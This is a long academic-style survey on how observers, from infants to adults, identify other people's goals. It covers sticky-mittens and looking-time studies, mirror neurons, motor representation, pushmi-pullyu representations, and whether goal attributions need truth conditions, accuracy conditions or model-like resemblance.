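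*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reports that Gerson and Woodward replicated this effect twice. *Learning from their own actions* compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who only watched. Only those who had acted benefited, and the benefit did not generalise broadly to a new context. Van den Berg and Gredebäck judge the evidence that training affects how infants perceive other people's actions to be much stronger than the evidence that it improves their own reaching. Only five studies with independent data had measured reaching or grasping, and three of them found improvements, in different measures or at different times. This is a difficulty for the motor experience hypothesis, which holds that improved reaching causes the improved perception.

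In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) offer another explanation of why 3-month-olds fail Woodward's test. An actor who always reaches for the same toy in the same place might want to reach the toy or the place. Older infants assume that people reach for objects, but 3-month-olds may not assume either goal. Woo and colleagues gave untrained 3-month-olds different evidence about the goal and then measured how long they looked. The toys changed colour when the actor touched them, so the reach clearly had an effect.

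| What the infants saw first | Infants | Looking at a reach for a different object | Looking at a reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, same place | 20 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Same object, two places | 24 | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Same place, two objects | 24 | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Same place, two objects, with new arm paths at test | 24 | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |

The infants looked equally long at both reaches when the evidence was ambiguous, and otherwise looked longer at the reach that did not fit the evidence. A preference for familiar paths could explain the second row but not the third, where infants looked longer at the unfamiliar place. In a further experiment, the infants showed no such expectation when the actor's hand fell passively on the object. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the others over video calls. The fourth also checked whether a difference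 in how the actor used his hands could explain the change.

In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida pooled data from 650 infants aged 2 to 4 months, including most of those studied by Woo and colleagues. The pooled data did not include Sommerville's original data. In tests like Woodward's, unambiguous evidence about the goal increased the difference in looking by about 3.4 seconds, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 6.5. For mittens training, the estimate was 1.0 second, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.1. The larger estimate rests on little evidence, since only three of the 18 conditions made the goal unambiguous and two of those came from Woo and colleagues. In a more complex model that allowed for similarities between conditions from the same paper, the interval for unambiguous evidence also included zero, though the simpler model fitted the data better.

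Mittens may therefore help because infants learn something about causes or about what usually happens, as Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) suggest in *Exploring infant action processing*. Practice can still help later on. In *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) gave 80 nine-month-olds a session of training with a tool, which improved their performance on a goal-imitation task, especially among those who started with weaker skills.

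These results are a problem for the prediction-and-weakening loop if the observer must be able to perform the action. A 3-month-old who has never grasped anything would seem to have no plan for grasping that could generate predictions. The problem is less severe if motor representations develop before skilled movement, and van den Berg and Gredebäck note that even newborns slowly extend an arm towards objects. *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* also found motor activity in 9-month-olds as they predicted actions they could not perform. Goal tracking itself needs only some process that keeps the represented outcome in line with the action, and in young infants that process might not be motor.

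### Preferences between two outcomes

Woodward's infants also seem to expect something about a reach that has not begun. The loop cannot explain this, since it needs a movement to work on. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, raised this and other problems for Butterfill and Apperly's theory of minimal mindreading, a fast and limited way of following what other people are doing and what they register about their surroundings. The theory defines the goal of some movements as the outcome they have the function of bringing about. Michael and Christensen object that this definition does not explain how an infant works out which outcome that is. For example, a hand that reaches for a tap will probably turn it on if the water is off, and turn it off or adjust it if the water is running.

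Michael and Christensen also describe experiments in which infants' expectations depend on the agent's earlier choices. In a 2005 study by Luo and Baillargeon, 5-month-olds saw a box repeatedly approach a cone. The infants expected the box to choose the cone again only if a cylinder had also been present during those approaches. In a 2007 study by Buresh and Woodward, 9- and 12-month-olds who had seen one person choose a toy had no expectation about which toy a different person would choose. Michael and Christensen argue that Butterfill and Apperly must either add a complicated set of special rules or give up the idea that infants' mindreading is largely separate from their general knowledge and reasoning.

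Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, accept neither option. They use the loop to explain how an observer identifies the goal of a present action, and they add a simple relation called "prefers" to explain expectations about future ones. It assigns a probability, p, to an agent a and a pair of outcomes ⟨o1, o2⟩. Two principles govern it:

- When a could act for o1 or for o2 and acts for o1, p increases.
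- When p meets a certain criterion and a could act for either outcome, a will not act for o2.

Butterfill and Apperly do not specify how much p increases or what the criterion is. Suppose, for example, that p = (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of choices so far and k is how often the agent chose o1. Before any choices, p is 1/2. After three reaches for the ball and none for the teddy, it is 4/5, and after six it is 7/8. If the criterion is 0.85, then after six reaches the observer will expect the agent not to reach for the teddy, and a reach for it will violate that expectation, as it seems to in Woodward's study.

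The relation also fits the other two experiments. A box that has only a cone to approach makes no choice, so p doesn't change. Each value of p belongs to one agent, so it doesn't carry over to another person. The relation could even accommodate the ambiguous case in Woo and colleagues' study. Repeated reaches for a bear on the left raise p both for the bear over the ball and for the left over the right, and these two preferences conflict when the toys change places.

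Other findings are harder to fit. In an experiment by Spaepen and Spelke, 12-month-olds who had seen someone choose a red female doll over a blue truck then expected her to choose a blue male doll over a red truck. The outcomes in the pair must therefore be something like getting a doll and getting a truck, and the two principles do not explain how an infant comes to describe them that way. Luo and Baillargeon found in 2007 that 12.5-month-olds expected an agent to repeat her choice only if she had been able to see the other object, so what an agent "could" do must depend on what she can see. The order of choices also seems to matter. According to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Duh and Wang found that 14-month-olds formed an expectation about an inconsistent person only if her first three actions were on the same object. A rule that only counts choices, like the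 formula above, would give the same result in any order.

Infants may also use goals to work out how many agents there are. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (Mascaro and Kovács, 2026), 9-month-olds watched a film of two gloved hands whose owner or owners were behind a screen. One hand lined up three blocks and reached for a fourth, and the other hand grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to reveal one person or two. A comparison group saw the film with the fourth block edited out, so that the second hand no longer seemed to prevent anything. The two groups differed in how they looked at one person and at two, which suggests that the conflict had led infants to expect two people. There were only 16 infants in each group and the result was just significant (p = 0.044). If it holds up, infants connect goals with agents and expect one agent's goals not to conflict, a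 rule that the preference relation doesn't include.

A value of "prefers" can be more or less accurate. If p is 0.9 and the agent would choose the ball nine times out of ten, the value is exactly right, even if she reaches for the teddy this time. But the expectation that she won't reach for it this time is either true or false, and her reach makes it false. Both the value and the expectation concern what the agent will do, not the state of mind that leads her to do it.

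The preference relation also depends on another process to identify the goal of each action, because p increases when the agent acts *for* an outcome, whether or not the agent achieves it. If the shopper reaches for the butter but picks up margarine by mistake, his reach should raise p for butter over margarine. An observer whose tracking process selected the margarine would instead raise p for margarine over butter. The observer would predict his next purchase less accurately, without having formed a false belief about what he wanted.

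## The same motor representation in acting and in watching

The prediction-and-weakening loop requires a bystander's motor system to represent the outcome of someone else's action. The best-known evidence that it can do so comes from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it sees another individual perform the same kind of action. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma discovered them in the early 1990s in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys. Mirror neurons raise a problem for the distinction between practical and theoretical intentionality. The shopper's motor representation of grasping the butter has a practical function because it guides his hand. In the bystander, the same kind of representation seems to have the theoretical function of fitting what the shopper is doing.

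### Mirror neurons and mindreading

About a third of mirror neurons respond only when the performed and observed movements match closely. For example, a cell may fire for a grip between finger and thumb but not for a grip with the whole hand. The rest generalise across similar ways of reaching the same goal, according to Pacherie and Dokic (2006) in *From mirror neurons to joint actions*. In a 2001 experiment by Umiltà and colleagues, the cells fired even when a screen hid the end of a reach, if the monkey had seen a target behind the screen. When the monkey knew that there was no target, the cells did not fire for the same arm movement.

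The first evidence for a similar system in humans was indirect. Fadiga and colleagues found in 1995 that watching hand actions made people's motor systems more excitable, specifically for the muscles they would use in the same action. In 2010, Mukamel and colleagues recorded from single cells in neurosurgical patients and found some that responded both when the patients performed a hand grasp and when they watched one.

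In 1998, Vittorio Gallese, who helped discover mirror neurons, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that these cells are a primitive version of mindreading, or perhaps its evolutionary precursor. Mindreading is the ability to represent psychological states such as intentions and beliefs. Their proposal draws on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by copying their mental processes. To predict White's next move in chess, for example, a person can pretend to have White's preferences and see what decision follows. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that people apply a tacit theory of how minds work.

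Gallese and Goldman treated the activity of mirror neurons as a plan to perform an action. When an observer's mirror neurons fire, the brain normally stops the plan from producing movement, and the observer can use the plan to infer what the agent was planning from what the agent did. They also assumed that the observer, who can see who is acting, "tags" the plan as belonging to that agent. This tag has the same function as the heading on the detective's guess.

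Mirror neurons probably could not supply the tag themselves. Pacherie and Dokic distinguish the information a cell carries from what it represents. A mirror neuron carries the information that an agent is acting on an object, because its firing correlates with such events. But they argue that a system represents a feature of the world only if it can misrepresent that feature and can also represent a contrasting alternative. Mirror neurons respond to present actions but do not represent them as present, since they cannot represent an action as past. Similarly, they could represent an action as one's own only if they could also represent an action as someone else's. Pacherie and Dokic conclude that the cells contribute to representations that do not specify who is acting, and that understanding someone as an agent requires further mechanisms.

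### Jacob's case against the proposal

Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, starts from the idea that reading someone's mind means forming a belief about their psychological state. Jacob (2009), in *The tuning-fork model of human social cognition*, adds that if psychological states are representations, a belief about one is a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation. Copying an agent's motor activity does not produce such a belief. Goldman accepts this much, because an observer who lacks the concept of an intention cannot attribute one.

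Even a perfect copy of the motor activity would not reveal why the agent acted. Jacob distinguishes a motor intention, which guides a movement such as pressing a switch, from a prior intention, such as turning on the light in order to read. The same press can serve an intention to turn the light on or off. In another example, the same man is both Dr Jekyll, a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients, and Mr Hyde, a sadist who makes exactly the same cuts in victims who are awake. An observer who copied his hand movements would represent the same motor intention both times and could not tell whether he was healing or torturing.

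Copying may not be necessary either. Adults readily describe moving triangles and circles as chasing or comforting one another, though no human movement matches what the shapes do. Mirror neurons also respond in ways that a simple copying account would not predict. They do not fire when a monkey watches someone mime a grasp with no target, although the monkey can make that movement. But after monkeys had watched people pick up food with sticks and pliers for two months, some of their mirror neurons fired at the sight of these actions, which Jacob notes the monkeys could not perform.

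Defenders of the proposal have tried to show that the cells respond to more than the immediate movement. In 2005, Fogassi and colleagues recorded cells in the inferior parietal lobule, another area with mirror neurons, while monkeys grasped food either to eat it or to put it in a container. Most of the cells fired differently during the grasp depending on what came next. The same was true of most mirror neurons when the monkeys watched an experimenter do these things. In a brain-imaging study that year, Iacoboni and colleagues showed people a hand grasping a mug, either at a table laid for tea or among the remains of a finished tea. A region thought to be rich in mirror neurons responded more strongly when the setting suggested drinking than when it suggested clearing up. The settings shown without the hand produced no such difference.

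Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that mirror neurons form chains. Some cells respond to the present grasp, and others, called logically related mirror neurons, respond to the act most likely to follow, such as bringing the mug to the mouth. Jacob objects that the setting could have revealed the intention before the motor system responded. The monkeys could see whether there was a container, and the people could see whether the tea was finished. The extra motor activity might then result from identifying the intention. Jacob also argues that if the observer's cells represent drinking while the agent's represent grasping, the observer's brain is predicting the agent's next movement rather than copying the present one.

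His own account, which follows Gergely Csibra, relies on two kinds of calculation used to explain motor control. A forward model starts from a copy of a motor command and predicts what the movement will look and feel like. Only the shopper has a copy of his command. An inverse model starts from an intention and works out a motor command that would carry it out. A bystander can do this too if there is some other way to identify the intention, such as noticing where the shopper is looking. The bystander's motor system then predicts how the shopper will reach for the butter. On this account, the bystander has represented the shopper's intention before mirror neurons contribute.

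The prediction-and-weakening loop also works from an outcome to movements, but a failed prediction in the loop can help correct a bad first guess. Jacob's inverse model needs an additional step to make such a correction.

### Replication and the information in movements

In *After all, it's still replication*, Barlassina (2011) defends the idea that mirror neurons copy the agent's brain activity. He argues that ordinary mirror neurons still do this even if logically related ones do not, but concedes that this is only a partial answer. He also suggests that a copy need not occur at the same time as the original. For example, if a pilot practises an emergency landing in a simulator and has to make a real one the next day, the practice was still a simulation of the real landing. Barlassina expects Jacob not to share this intuition, so he relies mainly on the data from Fogassi and colleagues.

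They had tested 41 mirror neurons both while the monkey acted and while it watched. By Barlassina's count, 19 were logically related neurons. Fifteen of these fired when the monkey grasped food to eat it, and 13 of the 15 showed the same preference when it watched someone else. The other four fired when the monkey grasped food to place it, and three of them showed the same preference when it watched. So for 16 of the 19 neurons, or 84%, the activity in an observer would match the activity in the corresponding neurons of an agent. Both would represent the agent's next act while the agent was still grasping.

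This is a good answer to Jacob's claim that prediction excludes copying. But it does not show that the copying produces an attribution of intention, and Barlassina says correlation is not enough to establish this. He also does not address Jacob's point that the food and the container could have revealed the intention first.

More recent work challenges the assumption that different intentions leave the movement unchanged. When people shelve books, they typically grasp a book lower on its spine if it is going to a higher shelf, so an observer could learn something about the destination from the grip before the book moves. A 2020 study by Patri and colleagues supports the idea that details of a movement carry information about intention. It also found that temporarily disrupting the inferior parietal lobule impaired people's ability to attribute intentions to actions. Soriano and colleagues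 had proposed in 2018 that such details help to select the most probable chain of acts. This work weakens Jacob's argument in ordinary cases, where intending to eat and intending to place can produce slightly different grasps. The argument still applies to Jekyll and Hyde, whose movements are identical by stipulation.

*Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* argues that mirroring can contribute to understanding an action but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The paper compares mirroring to contagious yawning, which may help a person infer that someone else is bored but is not the same as recognising boredom. People can also work out intentions when there is no movement to mirror. Someone who hears that Johnny bought graham crackers, chocolate and marshmallows can infer that he intends to make s'mores. The paper also cites findings that monkeys' mirror neurons do not respond to actions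 on a screen, though the monkeys seem to understand them. Later recordings by Caggiano and colleagues weaken that evidence, because some mirror neurons did respond to filmed actions, though fewer than responded to live ones.

### One representation with two jobs

The proposal that motor representations help an observer identify goals also faces an objection from direction of fit, which Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2020) raise against their own view in *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*. When a motor representation controls the shopper's action, it is directive, and his hand is supposed to end up on the butter. When it helps a bystander identify his goal, it seems descriptive, because it can help only if the outcome it represents is his goal. But if these are representations of a single kind, that kind seems to have two incompatible directions of fit.

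In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, Ruth Millikan (1995) accepts that one representation can be both directive and descriptive. Her main example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, with a content like "come here and eat". It is also descriptive, with a content like "there is food here", because it can benefit the chicks only if there is food there. Millikan assumes that the chicks simply come, without combining a belief about where the food is with a desire to eat. In her view, such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions, which an animal can use only once it can combine the two by inference.

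She suggests that human intentions also have this double character, because people use them both to guide their actions and to plan around what they will do. If so, the shopper's intention to buy butter would have a truth condition as well as a satisfaction condition, and it would be false if he came home with margarine. This conflicts with the view that only the sentence "I am going to buy butter" is false in that case. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* extends the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in language-processing software.

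Millikan also mentions the premotor cells of monkeys, which she says people informally called "monkey see monkey do cells". By analogy, she speculates that children's imitation may depend on representations that picture what someone else is doing and direct the child to do the same. This suits an infant who sticks out its tongue when an adult does, but it less clearly suits the bystander in the dairy aisle. Unlike the hen's call, which does its job when the chicks come, the bystander's representation can do its job even if the bystander never reaches for butter.

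A more general criticism comes from Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. He argues that Millikan's account, combined with standard teleosemantics, makes every possible representation a pushmi-pullyu representation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A representation has a consumer that uses it to bring about some effect E.
2. The explanation of how the consumer has succeeded in this must mention some condition S, such as the presence of food.
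3. By the standard theory, the representation therefore describes S.
4. By Millikan's account, anything with the function of making a consumer bring about E also directs it to bring about E.
5. So every representation both describes and directs.

If this is right, the detective's written record would also be an order of some kind. The theory then could not explain how pure descriptions and pure directions arose from more primitive signals, although that explanation was supposed to be one of its main attractions.

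A defender could reply that only representations tied to a particular response are directive. A belief about where the butter is can lead to many different actions, so it does not direct any of them. Artiga answers that on the standard theory, what a representation describes depends on what its consumer needs to bring about its effects. If the belief were not supposed to help produce any particular effect or set of effects, nothing would fix what it described. He does not say whether philosophers should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise the standard theory.

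### The oven dial

Sinigaglia and Butterfill offer a reply that does not require one representation to have two directions of fit. They compare a motor representation to an oven dial, which normally controls the temperature. If someone sets the dial to 220 degrees when the oven is at 170, the oven is supposed to heat up to match the dial, and the thermostat keeps the heating element on until it does.

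Suppose the oven also has a light that stays on until the oven reaches the temperature on the dial. Someone can find out how hot the oven is by quickly turning the dial down from 220, before the temperature changes. The light stays on at 200 and 180 and goes off at 170, so the dial now shows the oven's temperature. If the person had misjudged where the light went off and stopped at 160, the dial would be wrong by ten degrees, and they would correct the error by turning the dial, not by cooling the oven.

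The dial works the same way in both systems. In the smaller one, which consists of the dial, thermostat, heating element and oven, the oven is supposed to match the dial. The larger one also includes a person who uses the dial as a thermometer and keeps the temperature from changing in the meantime, so there the dial is supposed to match the oven. Sinigaglia and Butterfill conclude that a thing has a direction of fit only relative to a system, and that nothing here has two directions of fit relative to the same system.

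In the bystander, the smaller system is the planning-like motor process, in which a representation of grasping the butter has the function of producing a grasp. The larger system also includes whatever stops the bystander from carrying out the grasp, and its function is to predict the goals of other people's actions. In the loop, a failed prediction, like the light staying on, is a sign that the setting needs to change.

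Interference between acting and watching does not make the reply incoherent, though one might worry about cases in which both systems work at once. Jacob describes an experiment in which people moved an arm back and forth while watching a person or a robot make similar or conflicting movements. Their own movements were disturbed only when a person made conflicting ones. This suggests that watching and acting can draw on the same motor processes at the same moment, and that the separation between them is imperfect. Similarly, a cook who turned the dial to read the temperature of a working oven might also affect the cooking.

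Like a map, the dial can be right or wrong without expressing a proposition. It gives a reading of this oven only because of how it is connected and how someone is using it. The bystander's motor representation could represent the shopper's goal in the same way.

### Skill in acting and skill in observing

The oven dial shows at most that a shared motor representation is possible. To show that such a representation helps observers, Sinigaglia and Butterfill cite evidence that people skilled at an action are also better at judging it in others.

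In a 2008 experiment, Aglioti and colleagues showed clips of the beginning of a basketball shot to players, novices, and a group of coaches and sports journalists, and asked whether the ball would go in. The players were right significantly more often than the coaches and journalists, who had watched a great deal of basketball but did no better than the novices. Comparing shorter and longer clips suggested that only the players made full use of the shooter's body movements, while the others may have relied more on the path of the ball.

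This comparison could not show whether playing had caused the difference, because people who become good players might have been better observers to begin with. In a 2012 study, Urgesi and colleagues therefore gave people who did not play volleyball 12 two-hour training sessions over three weeks. One group practised floating serves, another watched videos of them and heard them explained, and a control group had training that did not involve them. Before and after the training, all three groups predicted whether serves would land in or out. Some clips stopped when the hand touched the ball, and others started at that moment. Only the group that had practised the serve became significantly better at predicting from the body movements, and only the group that had watched it became better at predicting from the flight of the ball.

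People who practise a serve also see themselves doing it. In 2006, Casile and Giese prevented this by blindfolding people while they learned to walk with an unusual timing between arms and legs. The participants then became more accurate at visually identifying walks with different timings. After training, those who performed the new walk better also identified it better. There was no such correlation before training. Seeing the movement during practice can't explain the improvement, although the learners could still feel how their limbs were moving.

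These experiments show that practice can improve observation, but they do not test goal attribution. Everyone watching a basketball player shoot already knows that the player wants the ball to go in, so the players in Aglioti's study were better at predicting whether the shot would succeed, not at identifying its goal. Casile and Giese tested whether people could recognise a way of walking, and walkers whose movements are timed differently might all be going to the same place.

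Experiments that interfere with the observer's motor system are more directly relevant. Sinigaglia and Butterfill cite several in which restraining observers' bodies or applying magnetic pulses to their brains made them less likely to look ahead to an action's target, or made them slower or less accurate at judging its goal. These results suggest that motor representations contribute to goal judgements, at least for small-scale actions such as grasping. Sinigaglia and Butterfill caution against assuming the same about a politician's skill at winning elections.

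### The interface problem

Even if motor representations do contribute, it is unclear how they could inform a judgement such as "he is reaching for the butter". Sinigaglia and Butterfill call this the interface problem. The influence must depend on content, since representing a grasp of the butter should lead the bystander to a judgement about butter, not margarine. But a motor representation is suited to controlling a hand, whereas a judgement is a true-or-false thought that can serve as a reason for other thoughts. Sinigaglia and Butterfill consider four possible answers.

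The simplest proposal, which they call Identity, is that an observer's motor representations are already a kind of knowledge, so no link between the two needs explaining. This fits poorly with their earlier argument that motor representations cannot include the idea of a goal. If the bystander's motor system represents only the grasping of the butter, it is hard to see how that representation could amount to knowing that grasping the butter is the shopper's goal.

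On another answer, Inference, the observer reasons from the motor representation to the judgement. This would require no new kind of mental process, but it seems to need another premise. To get from "grasping the butter" to "grasping the butter is his goal", the observer must also assume that outcomes represented while watching someone are that person's goals.

Both answers would be harder to defend if people sometimes represented a goal in their motor system without knowing what the goal was, even though they had no inconsistent beliefs and had not missed a simple inference. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a similar mismatch between motor representations and intentions. The syndrome usually follows brain damage that includes the connection between the two hemispheres. One patient intended to let her tea cool, but one of her hands began to bring the cup to her mouth, and she had to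 use the other to put it back. Nothing suggests that she was reasoning badly or knowingly had incompatible intentions. Sinigaglia and Butterfill propose looking for comparable mismatches in observers.

In 2017, Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie suggested a different link between intentions and motor representations. Some action concepts, such as reaching with the hand, are associated with stored patterns for performing the action, though for humans the concept of wagging a tail normally isn't. If the association also works in reverse, seeing someone reach would activate the stored pattern, which would make the observer more likely to think of reaching, without any inference or translation. Something else would still be needed to get from thinking of reaching to judging that this man is reaching for this packet.

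The remaining answer, Experience, is that motor representations affect how an observer experiences an action, and this experience gives the observer a reason for a judgement about the action's goal. This could perhaps supply what the other answers leave out, if the bystander experiences the man's movement as a reach for the butter. Sinigaglia and Butterfill imagine a test in which a solid barrier stands across the possible path of a hand. Suppose people judged that the hand had followed that path but reported that they had not seen it pass through the barrier, and did not do the same for moving shapes. Their judgement about the hand would then seem to depend on more than visual experience of movement. Sinigaglia and Butterfill admit that such a clear result is unlikely. They also accept that how a motor representation could shape an experience, and how an experience could support knowledge,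 are no easier to understand than the original problem.

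## Truth, accuracy and usefulness as standards for the observer

A judgement such as "he is reaching for the butter" is true or false, however the observer reaches it. But an observer may track someone's goal without ever forming a judgement, and can still be wrong about what that goal is. Suppose Nora crosses a kitchen to get a cup from a cupboard that holds both cups and plates. Tom thinks she wants a plate. He correctly predicts that she will walk to the cupboard, but he seems to have made a mistake about Nora. The kind of mistake depends on the standard that his representation of her goal has to meet.

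### The argument for truth conditions

One argument that observers need representations with truth conditions runs as follows:

1. An observer can be mistaken about an agent's goal even when the observer's prediction succeeds.
2. Two observers can disagree about an agent's goal, and then at most one of them is right.
3. Observers reason with attributions. They deny them, put them into "if" sentences and draw conclusions from them.
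4. Only representations with truth conditions make such mistakes, disagreements and reasoning possible.
5. So an observer who attributes goals needs representations with truth conditions.

Adults plainly make mistakes, disagree and reason in these ways, but the premise that only truth conditions make this possible is doubtful. A mistake requires a standard of correctness, and truth is only one such standard. A disagreement requires two representations that cannot both be correct. Reasoning with "not" and "if" seems to require more, but some observers may never do it. An infant who expects a hand to go to the ball can be mistaken about the person's goal without being able to think "if she wants the ball, she will throw it".

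### Correct predictions and mistaken attributions

The simplest alternative to truth is usefulness. By this standard, an attribution is good if it helps the observer predict what the agent will do. Tom's attribution meets this standard because it helps him predict that Nora will walk past, so he can pull in his chair before she does.

But an observer can make a correct prediction from an incorrect attribution, or an incorrect prediction from a correct one. Suppose four people watch Nora, and the kitchen has a second cupboard by the window. Nora walks to the first cupboard to get a cup.

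| Observer | Goal attributed to Nora | Where the observer thinks she will find it | Is the predicted walk correct? | Is the attribution true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | a plate | the first cupboard | yes | no |
| Leila | a cup | the first cupboard | yes | yes |
| Omar | a cup | the cupboard by the window | no | yes |
| Pia | a plate | the cupboard by the window | no | no |

Omar is right about Nora's goal, but his prediction fails because he is wrong about the kitchen. Tom's prediction happens to succeed because of the situation in the kitchen, even though he is wrong about her goal. Each prediction depends on the observer's other beliefs as well as on the attribution, so a single success or failure does not show whether the attribution was right.

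A defender of usefulness could point out that Tom also expects Nora to come away with a plate, and that this prediction will fail when she takes out a cup. But if the phone rings and she turns back before she opens the door, none of Tom's predictions fails, yet he still seems to have been wrong about what she wanted. The defender can reply that Tom would have predicted wrongly if she had gone on. The natural explanation for that error is that she wanted a cup. Someone who doubts that agents have determinate goals may reject this explanation and say that being wrong about a goal is nothing more than being prepared to predict wrongly. Either way, the standard is no longer the success of the predictions Tom actually made.

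People also use attributions for purposes other than prediction. Spaulding, in *Model Theory*, observes that when efficiency matters more than accuracy, people rely on quick, schematic ideas of others. They tend to model members of their own group on themselves and outsiders on stereotypes. When their motives are more self-serving, they explain what others do in ways that justify or condemn it. Tom might think Nora wants a plate because he believes her family always helps itself to other people's food. The attribution would serve him by confirming a view he already held. If serving the observer's purposes were the only standard, he would have made no mistake. Spaulding does not draw that conclusion, since she wants a theory of mindreading to explain when people are likely to be accurate.

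### Accuracy and maps

A standard that makes Tom wrong must therefore refer to Nora and not just to how well he does, though it may not have to be truth. According to *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* (Steiner, 2019), philosophers usually define content by truth conditions or satisfaction conditions, but some, such as Tyler Burge, use the more modest notion of accuracy conditions. If Tom sees Nora's hand as 10 centimetres from the cupboard door when it is 12 centimetres away, his perception is slightly inaccurate. The statements "her hand is exactly 10 centimetres from the door" and "her hand is exactly a metre from the door" are equally false, although the first is more accurate.

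Maps are the best-studied example of representations that can be correct without having the form of a sentence. In the standard logical analysis, a predicate such as "is mountainous" has a gap, and filling it with a name gives a sentence that is true or false. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that maps work differently. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" contain the same words in different roles, but she could not construct a similar case for maps. A map also represents many spatial relations at once. Moving the marker for a post office changes its represented distance from every other marker. Someone who changes one distance in a written list has to correct the others separately, and may leave the list inconsistent.

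Maps and sentences also differ in what makes two of them conflict. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, describes the Absence Intuition: if a map has a marker for mountains, it represents a place without the marker as having no mountains. Sentences do not generally work like this, since "Ben Nevis is a mountain" does not imply that nothing else is. Tom's "Nora wants a plate" and Leila's "Nora wants a cup" are both true if she wants both, so the two observers contradict each other only if one of them adds something like "and nothing else". If each instead had a map-like representation that marked whatever Nora wanted in the kitchen, Tom's would mark only the plates and Leila's only the cups. The absence of the other marker would make the two representations incompatible, even without a word or symbol for "not".

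Camp doubts that a missing marker always means that the thing is absent. If a host sketches the route to a party and draws one petrol station just before an important turning, nobody concludes that the route has no others. The meaning of a missing marker depends on the map's purpose. The same would be true of the observers' representations. One that helps Tom get out of Nora's way need not mark everything she wants.

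Map-like representations are less suited to reasoning. Tom can think, "If she wants a plate, she will need a fork," without believing that she wants a plate, so the attribution must have the same content whether he believes it or only supposes it. Maps have few ways to represent something as merely supposed. General claims are also hard to represent on a map. Camp points out that a map cannot show just that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because the map-maker has to place a person or type of person somewhere. Similarly, it would be hard for a map-like state to represent that Nora wants something from the kitchen without indicating what it is or where.

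These limits are not absolute. According to Camp, a map-maker could use stripes to mean "or", or a solid colour for the "if" part of a conditional and stripes for the rest. But these markings need special meanings and, unlike sentences, do not seem to allow conditions within conditions without limit. Reasoning of this kind therefore gives the best support for the claim that observers need propositions, but only for observers who reason this way, such as Tom and Leila when they argue about Nora.

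However, the example of maps doesn't show that the other observers can do without truth. Tim Crane argues that pictures are accurate rather than true, because accuracy, unlike truth, comes in degrees. Camp agrees that this contrast reflects a real difference between kinds of representation, but thinks people often assess maps for truth too. She suggests that a whole map is true if some region of the world contains the things its markers stand for, arranged in the relevant spatial relations. In *The Contents of Maps*, King (2024) adds that people talk of believing or doubting a map, which suggests that its content is something a person can believe.

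Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On that definition, a map-like representation of Nora's goal could express the same proposition as the sentence "Nora is after a cup", because the two would be correct in the same situations, though the map-like representation would lack the sentence's structure. This definition makes the premise that observers need truth conditions easier to defend, but less informative about what goes on in the observer. For example, Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that the cognitive maps mammals use to find their way, unlike beliefs, are not made up of concepts. An animal with such a map could be wrong about where it is without having the concept of a location.

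If the standard is accuracy, Tom's mistake is a matter of degree. He is closer to the facts than someone who thinks Nora is going to put out a fire, but how much closer depends on what is being compared. If the plates stand 20 centimetres to the left of the cups, his representation of where Nora's hand will end up is 20 centimetres out. If we compare what the objects are for, a glass by the window may be closer to a cup than a plate on the same shelf is. An ordinary map represents a space in which distances are already defined, but there is no single space of goals, so the size of Tom's error is undefined until someone chooses a way to measure it.

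### Resemblance to a model

Another proposal is that the observer uses something that resembles the agent, without making any claim about her. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, applies this idea to folk psychology, the ordinary practice of explaining and predicting what people do by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to them. He starts from how scientists use models. A biologist can describe an imaginary population that evolves by natural selection on a single gene, and work out what will happen to it, without claiming that any real population is like that. The biologist makes a claim about a real population later, by saying that it resembles the model in certain respects.

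Scientists can make different claims with the same model. One may use it only to predict what a system will do, while another takes it as an accurate representation of the system's inner workings. Godfrey-Smith calls these different construals of the model. He suggests that people likewise build a simple psychological profile of someone from a few beliefs, hopes and fears, and often use it without settling on a construal. He concludes that many everyday attributions "do not have definite truth conditions".

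The construal tends to become more definite when more depends on it. In Godfrey-Smith's examples, a driver who wonders whether the car ahead wants to turn left needs only a prediction, while a court that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired a gun is interested in what was going on inside him. While Tom only needs to know whether to pull in his chair, his profile of someone who wants a plate resembles Nora in the one respect that matters. But if a valuable cup gets broken and people ask why she went to the cupboard, the profile has to match her motive, which it fails to do. On this view, Tom makes an error only when he offers the profile as an account of her motive, not when he uses it to decide about the chair.

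The philosopher Daniel Stoljar objected that people can use a statement with a single definite meaning in many ways. "Nora wants a plate" might always be a claim about her motive, even when Tom cares only about where she will walk. Godfrey-Smith accepts this possibility but thinks it leaves something unexplained. If the real standard for attributing a desire is demanding, why do people find it useful and acceptable to attribute desires without evidence that anyone meets it? If the standard is low, why do some situations seem to require a much higher one?

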